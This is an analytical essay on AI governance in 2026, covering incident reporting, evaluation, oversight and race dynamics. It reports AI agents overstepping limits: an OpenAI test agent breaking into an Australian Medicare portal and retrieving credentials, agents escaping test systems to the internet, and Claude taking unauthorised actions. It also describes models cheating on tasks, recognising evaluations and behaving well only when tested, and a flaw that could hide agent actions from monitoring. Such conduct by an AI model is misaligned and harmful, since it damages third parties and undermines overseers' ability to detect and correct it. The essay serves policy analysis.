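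ARI's other main complaint is that SB 53 sets no minimum for companies' commitments. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI preferred New York's bill, which at the time required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. But Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* finds that neither state's law now requires companies to reduce risks in any specific way. The EU's act does require them to reduce risks, but it doesn't specify by how much or how to measure the reduction. A European official who suspects that a safeguard is too weak can act, but has no agreed standard for judging it.

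ARI wrote before Illinois passed its audit law, which will partly address the lack of verification from 2028 but does not set a minimum standard. Audits will take place only once a year, so an incident on a random day would occur six months before the next audit on average. The auditor might still miss it unless the company had noticed it or allowed a search of the raw logs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could ask questions every day and might notice that nobody was searching the logs. This would help more with problems the company has overlooked than with problems it wants to hide, because the company controls the evaluators' access and no government has a right to hear what they learn.

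### The break-in at an Australian government portal

An incident in June 2026 shows where the delays arise. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

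The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, and counting from then to 10 September gives a slightly higher figure of 84 days.

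| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
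| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. If the clock had started on 12 August, California's 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by 14 days, to 27 August. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will use would have saved 26 days. Even then, Australia would have heard nothing for 57 days after the break-in. (OpenAI may have found the incident slightly before 12 August, in which case a deadline would have saved a little more.)

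This assumes that a reporting deadline applied, which it may not have. The American state laws generally don't require developers to report a break-in that injures nobody, and a report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

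The other 54 days passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in, which it found only because it started reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives companies no reason to look for problems, and those that search carefully will have more to report. Legislators could correct this by requiring companies to monitor their training runs, or by running the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have found the problem.

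Monitoring can greatly shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident, which no reporting deadline can do. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches training in real time and that an alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he credits this with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. However, such an alarm catches only the behaviour its designers thought to look for.

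The Australian authorities did not find the break-in themselves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had sent the email to a public tip address, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. A government that wants fast reports also needs an office that reads them and knows whom to call.

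The first report was also wrong on an important point. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open other parts of a system. OpenAI apologised for the incident in a public statement on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's account of that statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early reports often contain mistakes, so a regulator needs to see the underlying logs as well as the company's summary.

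Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the idea and is extending its review back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, a claim the committee had little means of confirming.

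### When the measurements disagree

Even if developers reported promptly and honestly, regulators would still find it hard to judge how capable a model is. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The values were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider any of them robust.

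The highest value is roughly 24 times the lowest. Suppose a law required a licence for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt at 11.3 hours but need a licence at 71. Its legal status would depend on the scoring convention, and its developer would have a strong reason to argue for the one that produced the lowest number.

The law could specify how to score attempts in which a model cheats, but every choice has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a very capable model that often cheats will look weak. If it counts as success, the result partly measures flaws in the test. Excluding those attempts also distorts the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do. A cautious regulator could always use whichever method gives the highest result, in line with the large safety margins that Bengio and colleagues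 recommend, but the rules would then cover many harmless models.

Compute thresholds are much easier to verify than limits on capability, because an inspector with access to the records can count operations. They are also cruder, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites evidence that frontier models detect evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour. If a model would do something dangerous in one task out of 100, an evaluator who ran 300 realistic tests would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognised four tests in five and behaved well in all of those, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. The evaluator could then easily approve a model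 that would misbehave thousands of times once millions of people used it.

Reading a model's reasoning might reveal that it had recognised the test, but developers report that their ability to monitor model reasoning has declined.

### Overseers who understand less than the system

Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, published two papers in 2026 about what happens to oversight as AI becomes more capable than its overseers. He argues that theories of government take for granted what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough equality of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. Both papers judge institutions on six dimensions:

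- **Legitimacy:** people can understand and reasonably accept the reasons for decisions that bind them.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what an institution does, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** someone has both the legal authority and the practical means to correct a system or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, even if they never use it.
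- **Subsidiarity:** decisions stay at the lowest level of government that can make them effectively.
- **Institutional resilience:** when one part fails, the rest continues to work.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the six dimensions to an imagined superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role and must renew it regularly. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, but still finds structural failures on four of the dimensions. Structural failures come from the gap in ability between the system and humans, and would persist however people built the system.

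Legitimacy fails because citizens could not follow the system's reasons even with full access to them. Non-domination fails because a system so much more capable than its overseers could interfere with them under any constitution. Rost thinks these two problems need new political theory. Subsidiarity fails because the system would outperform lower levels of government, so legislatures would keep handing it more tasks. Resilience fails because everything would depend on a single system. Better institutional design, such as independent review of the system's mandate and several AI systems that check one another, might solve these last two problems. Rost considers the accountability and corrigibility problems contingent because technical progress might resolve them.

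He also argues that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. With a superintelligence, people would need to be able to evaluate what it does in order to assess its reasons, demand explanations or contest its decisions. Adding more checks of this kind would give little extra protection, because they would all fail if people lacked that ability.

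The paper concerns an AI system that governs people, so it applies most directly to the final step of Plan A and to the "AI leviathan", and less to a company that must satisfy a licensing board. Rost also considers the objection that a system beyond human understanding was bound to fail his tests because they come from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish good human institutions from bad ones, but it only partly answers the objection, because the imagined system fails the legitimacy test almost by definition.

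### Six arrangements that already exist

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six real arrangements on the same dimensions, giving 36 ratings of strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost orders the arrangements roughly by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and is included only because people often propose it as a model for AI.

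| Arrangement | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring tools in American criminal sentencing | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Accountability, corrigibility | Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity | Resilience | None |
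| EU AI Act | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| IAEA nuclear inspections | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, resilience | Corrigibility, non-domination | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | None | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

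The obstacle at the top of the table is ordinary secrecy. Any statistician could assess the best-known sentencing tool if its maker did not treat the method as a trade secret, so a disclosure law would largely solve the problem. Disclosure helps much less when a model behaves differently when it is being tested, or when a company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance. SB 53 leaves much of the last problem unsolved because each company writes the framework that the state then holds it to.

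Capability is hard to regulate partly because inspectors cannot check it the way they check nuclear facilities. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of enriched uranium without being better physicists than the people they inspect, but tests of an AI model cannot rule out a capability. Inspectors can still count AI chips, which is why the draft halt agreement and Plan A both start with chips. Under either proposal, counting will not be enough once regulators have to decide which models are safe enough to use.

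Rost offers these patterns as hypotheses for other researchers to test. He made every rating himself and considers some of them borderline. With six cases, he cannot tell whether oversight is weak because the AI is so capable or because the institution is new and has few powers. The British institute, for example, fails on corrigibility mainly because it has no legal power to demand access or block a release, and Parliament could grant those powers without understanding AI any better. The ratings also predate the start of EU enforcement in August 2026.

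### How regulators could compensate

A supporter of licensing can accept much of this and reply that a regulator does not need to understand a system as well as its developer does. The regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer, require a safety case and use AI tools to examine the evidence.

**The burden of proof** determines what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe. The FDA requires makers of medical devices to show that their products are safe and effective before selling them, and it can recall them afterwards. Rost rates the agency strong on accountability and corrigibility. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, mostly in radiology, but none that used generative AI. Rost sees the absence of generative AI devices as a possible sign that the agency lacks the tools to evaluate them. If so, this lack of tools delayed the makers but did not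 endanger patients.

The devices the FDA reviews are mostly narrow systems that its staff can still assess. If a frontier regulator could assess none of the models before it, strict licensing would again amount to a halt. Just Security proposes that regulators test powerful models and be able to withhold them, but only when a company wants to make them broadly available. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was never meant for release, so such a regulator would not have tested it.

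**A safety case** makes the regulator's job easier because the developer has to set out each claim and the evidence for it. A reviewer who finds one essential claim unsupported can reject the case without discovering every possible danger. If the case relied on a time horizon of 11.3 hours, the reviewer could ask what would follow if it were 270. The FDA uses a related method for devices that change after approval, in which the maker specifies in advance which changes it may make and needs a new review for any others. Rost thinks developers of frontier models could do the same, but warns that a model able to game its tests could also game these limits.

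AI tools could help with the volume of evidence. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, far more than people could read. In October the company was using its own models and about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

A regulator with access to the logs could run a similar search. Suppose it examined two billion runs containing 200 real incidents, using a tool that caught 90 per cent of them and raised a false alarm on one harmless run in 100,000. The tool would flag 180 real incidents along with about 20,000 false alarms. If each alarm took a person an hour to check, a dozen staff could finish in about a year. That is too slow to stop an attack, but it would allow the regulator to seriously check a company's own account.

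The regulator would need the legal right to see the logs and money for the computing. It could charge developers for this, as New York will to fund its new office. It would also need a tool that does not share the blind spots of the model under review. If the only AI good enough to inspect a company's models came from the same company, the check would be much less independent than it looked.

### What would settle the question

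The most direct test would be to plant problems and ask auditors to find them. A developer could hide a dangerous capability in a test model, or insert records of a break-in into its logs. Some auditors would see only published documents, while others could question staff, search the logs or examine the model. Comparing their results would show how much access an auditor needs. If auditors found all of 30 planted problems, they could be 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than about one in ten problems of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to find about 300 without a miss.

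Incident records would show how well outside checks work under ordinary conditions. A public register could state who found each incident first and how long it had gone unnoticed. The Illinois audits should supply useful evidence from 2028. Outside checks are working if auditors regularly find incidents that companies missed or left out, but the gap ARI describes will still be open if the press and the victims keep finding them first.

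If licences depended on capability, several teams would have to measure the same model independently before its release. A legal threshold would be workable if their results agreed within a factor of two and the model then performed similarly in real use. If the results still differed 24-fold, legislators would do better to base the threshold on computation and leave it to the developer to prove that the model is safe.

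Rost also describes evidence that would count against his hypotheses, such as an arrangement that kept strong accountability and corrigibility over AI far more capable than its overseers. He predicts that disclosure would still be enough for a very capable system that does not react to oversight, such as a program that predicts protein shapes. Other researchers could test both ideas by rating more cases independently.

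Even if auditors found every planted problem, they might still miss deception by a superintelligence. People would have designed the problems, so the auditors would have shown only that they could catch the kinds of deception people can devise.

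## Can the rules hold between rival companies and rival states?

A company that would be careful on its own may cut corners if it expects its rivals to. Better information lets a regulator see this but does not remove the motive, and rival governments have no regulator above them. Rules last only if each company or government expects to do better by keeping them than by breaking them.

### A race between two developers

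Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each can either finish its safety work or skip some of it to release sooner. The market is worth 100 points (all numbers here are illustrative). The companies split it evenly if they take equal care, but if only one cuts safety work, it releases first and takes 80 points. Each company that cuts safety work also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both companies would lose 200 points each, so each of them has an added expected loss of 20 points.

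The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A cuts safety | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 points by cutting safety and 50 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 10 points by cutting it too and nothing by being careful. Cutting safety is 10 points better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both cut safety and get 10 points each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

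A company has an incentive to cut safety because it gains 30 points from a larger market share and loses only 20 from the added risk. Its rival loses another 20, and the table doesn't count losses to anyone else. If a company would lose more than 300 points in a disaster, the added risk would outweigh the gain in market share, and the company would be careful without any rule.

A penalty changes the result if the expected fine exceeds the 10 points a company gains by cutting safety. A fine of 15 points would be enough if regulators caught every violation. If they caught only half, the expected fine would be 7.5 points and both companies would cut safety again. If a real company expected to gain 500 million dollars by releasing a model early, an EU fine of 600 million dollars would deter it only if it thought it had a more than 83 per cent chance of paying the full amount.

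Verification makes a fine more likely and lets each company promise to be careful for as long as the other is, but it does not change the payoffs by itself.

That promise can work if the companies meet in round after round. Suppose B responds to cheating by cutting safety in every later round. If A cheats, it gets 60 points once and 10 in each later round, instead of 50 every round. A can expect to do at least as well by showing restraint if the chance of another round is at least 20 per cent. Slow detection raises that threshold. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent each time, restraint is still better for A when cheating goes unpunished for two rounds, but not for three.

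The promise fails if the companies expect a last round. A company that thinks the first superintelligence will end the contest has no reason to fear what its rival might do afterwards. Repeated dealings may therefore keep companies careful with ordinary products but not while they are building superintelligence, when carelessness is most dangerous.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once seemed to promise that it would hold back regardless of what its rivals did. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's old safety framework set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

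Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now commits to holding back only where it has a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy also warns of the case in the payoff table where the careful company ends up with nothing. If one developer paused alone, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

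The old pledge may never have been as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

A conditional pledge is still worth something, because rivals can sustain restraint over repeated rounds if each stays careful as long as the others do. But this works only if they all make the same promise and can check on one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the condition was not temporary.

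### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that change, both leading American developers had paused some of their training, although no law required it.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some training, after Claude took unauthorised actions | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in August |
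| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI has ended its training pauses. It gave the date in August in its post *Path to Astra*, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement about October. OpenAI had sent teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from closed test systems and reached the live internet through weaknesses the company says it has repaired. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. Around the end of November,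 KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as halted and gave no new date.

Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) but still released new models in September and November. Its later delay was still in effect in early December. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted this delay, and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

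These decisions count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever slows down alone. They fit quite well with a fuller version, in which a company will be careful even if its rivals aren't, provided it expects to lose enough from a failure. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed probably raised the losses each company expected from another failure, through lawsuits, departing customers and new laws. OpenAI says its August pause followed from a standing commitment to slow or stop whenever it cannot make a system safe enough.

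OpenAI's two pauses were also short, adding up to 25 days. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Competitors did not wait during the pauses, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause.

An earlier example of restraint may have involved the largest sacrifice. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, the only situation in which its new policy still calls for holding back, and nobody has yet seen how it would act if it were behind.

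### Who can tell that a company has paused?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see when the run begins. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Securities law gave outsiders some assurance that AI law did not. The blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because its share-sale prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

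Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, though it suggests they did not see the delay as a serious loss.

Outsiders know slightly more about OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs. A rival deciding whether to match OpenAI's caution would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

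Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, so rivals may distrust a slowdown the leader proposes, even when the proposal is sincere.

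### Can competition reward care?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks competition can spread safe practices through a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a practice is possible and market pressure leads others to adopt it. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few of these messages. In the payoff table, if a reputation for care attracted staff and customers worth more than 10 points, a company would do better by being careful whatever its rival did.

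Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is a bad one, because Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and its best practices are still far from adequate. The reward is also likely to be larger for practices that recruits and customers can see, so it would do little to encourage an expensive safeguard that nobody outside the company knows about.

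Competition still appears to limit how long Anthropic will wait on its own. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. Anthropic's current wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. Some of the gap may be due to caution about an untested rule, since the company calls its 14-day wait an experiment.

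### A common limit

Companies could try to agree on a limit without waiting for a law. But Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to lower their models' perplexity below an agreed value until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and the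 company expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

The proposal suits a race because it binds everyone at the same point. OpenAI also put itself at some disadvantage by publishing measurements that help its competitors. But it acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without any fall in perplexity.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), the forum user Davidmanheim also points out that a limit on average error per token could treat equally good models differently. Tokens are the small pieces into which models divide text, and Anthropic's models use more of them per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units. If the first divides the passage into 125 tokens and the second into 150, their average errors are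 0.80 and 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, the second developer would have to stop and the first could continue. Measuring the error per character would remove this particular distortion.

Sam Altman supports the idea, and NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'* (2026) reports that he hopes the field can agree on common limits. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to it.

### National rules and the race between states

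A national law can end a race among a country's companies by binding all of them, but it doesn't reach foreign competitors. An essay in a Just Security symposium on AI governance argues that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Small countries have little choice but to follow others' rules, while the countries and companies with the most influence over AI have the least interest in restraining it.

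*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by asking who would govern AI and at what stage. Company policies and professional norms fail when the reward for taking a risk outweighs the disapproval it attracts. National standards look promising for governing how people use finished systems, but they are weaker for governing development and the spread of the technology, where countries can undercut one another.

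Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think some international governance is necessary. The table compares three of their options. A fourth, dominance by one country, might happen without any agreement.

| | Non-proliferation with norms of use | Verified limits | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives something up | Mainly states without the technology | All states, including the leaders | All states, in favour of one body that controls the most advanced AI |
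| Precedent | Strong, from nuclear weapons | None for a powerful military technology without a ready substitute | Many thinkers proposed it for nuclear weapons, but states never adopted it |
| Monitoring | Mostly of less powerful states | Intrusive, even for great powers | Less intrusive |
| Main problem | AI spreads more easily than nuclear material | Great powers may refuse inspection | Loss of national sovereignty |

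Non-proliferation has the best record, but it mainly keeps a technology from spreading and would leave the leading states free to race each other. Verified limits would deal with more of the danger, and both the draft halt agreement and Plan A depend on them.

The lack of a precedent is a serious objection. The great powers banned biological and chemical weapons, but they still had nuclear weapons to deter attack, so they arguably gave up something they could replace. A state that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute. International nuclear inspectors have also worked largely in regional powers, and the great powers have not accepted equally intrusive inspections.

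AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons in one respect. Inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful, but a state that shows inspectors its cyber weapons may make them useless, because a cyber weapon works only while the other side does not know about it. Inspecting chips avoids some of this problem, because the number of chips in a building reveals much less than the software running on them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect AI's concentrated supply chain to help. They conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible, and recommend steps that would be useful under several arrangements.

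### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. They start from what supporters of an American race already believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They then draw three consequences:

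1. **War.** A nuclear rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was ready. The project could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project or thought it could still win. The first contradicts the starting assumption, secrecy is unlikely at such a scale, and a rival that could still win would make victory uncertain.
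2. **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. A sudden leap in capability is the case in which control is most likely to fail, and a race leaves less time to prepare.
3. **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power at home. An American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

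If so, even the winner of a race does worse than it would under mutual restraint. In the payoff table, a state that races alone would get perhaps 40 points instead of 60. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, because it earns 50 points rather than 40. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because it earns 10 points rather than none. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

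Verification is much more powerful in this situation than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it only has to convince each side that the other is holding back, rather than support a punishment.

The dilemma states face depends on what their leaders believe. An official who thinks war and loss of control are unlikely will still expect the 60-point payoff for racing alone. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He fears being the careful party that gets nothing. Good verification could in principle ease that fear, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted to dominate the other.

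Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about detection because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, since the companies closest to superintelligence train commercial models, and any further advance would probably come from the same laboratories and kinds of data centre that serve ordinary customers. The new incident channel between the United States and China gives neither side a way to check on the other.

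### How a compute threshold decays

Rules also weaken when they aren't updated. SB 53's threshold is fixed at 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. The table shows how much computation would be needed to reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Fall in the computation required | After one year | After two years | After four years |
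|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

After two years, a model with today's capability would be close to the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations at the slower rate and well below it at the faster rate.

Nobody knows with much confidence how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 1.7-fold for image classifiers, through Scher and colleagues' threefold, to MIRI's figure of up to 60-fold for developers catching up with the frontier. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about eight and a half years at the lowest rate, and in just over one year at the highest. The estimates cover different tasks and periods, and some may count gains from better training data or from copying a stronger model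 that others exclude.

DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model, but its training used only about 3 per cent of the computing power set as SB 53's threshold.

Open-weight models create a more immediate problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. Better methods explain only part of how quickly they catch up. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, it falls by just 31 per cent in four months. Developers who catch up this fast therefore probably have large clusters or learn from the leaders' published results and models. A threshold could cover many of them, but only where the regulator has authority, so an American licence would not bind a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

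A licence that covers a few large firms in one country can restrict only those firms. Suppose a licensing authority takes six months to approve a leading model, and foreign developers release an open model that matches it in four. People could then download an unlicensed equivalent two months before the licensed model reached its first customer. This example may overstate the problem, because the four-month figure is for general capability, and open models could be further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Followers would also have less to copy if the leading model stayed unreleased.

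### Three ways to repair the threshold

Legislators could let an agency update the threshold, but the right update depends on what the threshold is meant to cover. It would have to fall threefold a year to keep covering today's capabilities, but rise about fourfold a year to keep covering only the most advanced models. The second figure is the rate at which frontier training has grown, according to the United Nations report on verification. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the two thresholds would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years, 144 times apart.

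The lower threshold guards better against misuse but would soon cover dozens of developers. After four years it would be close to 10²⁴ operations, which 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. The higher threshold is suited to the risk of a race to superintelligence and covers few companies, but it would free older dangerous models from the rules every year.

**Entity-based rules** apply to a company because of its size or its spending on AI research, and cover everything it does. They still apply if a developer finds a more efficient method, and they can cover models a company uses only internally. SB 53's revenue test is a partial example. Such rules miss a new company that catches up without spending much, and a revenue test also misses a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet, which a spending test would catch.

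**Controls on chips** apply to anyone who has the hardware, including unknown companies. They also weaken over time, as the computing needed to reach a given capability falls. Under the draft halt agreement, owners of 16 or fewer H100 chips would not have to register them. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, then after four years those 16 chips could reproduce a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train in about eight weeks of running time. If it falls threefold a year, they would need about two and a half years.

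Chip controls, entity-based rules and thresholds work best together. Regulators can use chip controls to find a large project, entity-based rules to cover the company that runs it, and a threshold to spare small developers needless paperwork. None of these can be enforced against a foreign company unless its government cooperates.

### Evidence that would decide it

Voluntary restraint between companies would look much stronger than the payoff table suggests if a second-placed company held back a major training run for three months while its rivals continued, and evaluators inside the company confirmed the dates. If companies pause only after public incidents or while they are comfortably ahead, governments should assume that restraint will disappear in a close race. Anthropic's planned January start offers an early test of verification, because its embedded evaluators could publish when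 the run began and what had improved by then.

A limit shared by at least two rivals would also be informative. They could measure their models per character on the same hidden text and let an outside body publish the results. The main test would be whether the first rival to reach the limit kept to it.

A small trial between states would reveal more than another declaration. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors for a few months, and each could secretly start a forbidden training run to see whether the inspectors noticed. If they did, it would support Katzke and Futerman's hope that verification can build trust. A refusal to admit inspectors to even one commercial site would support Emery-Xu and colleagues' doubts about verified limits.

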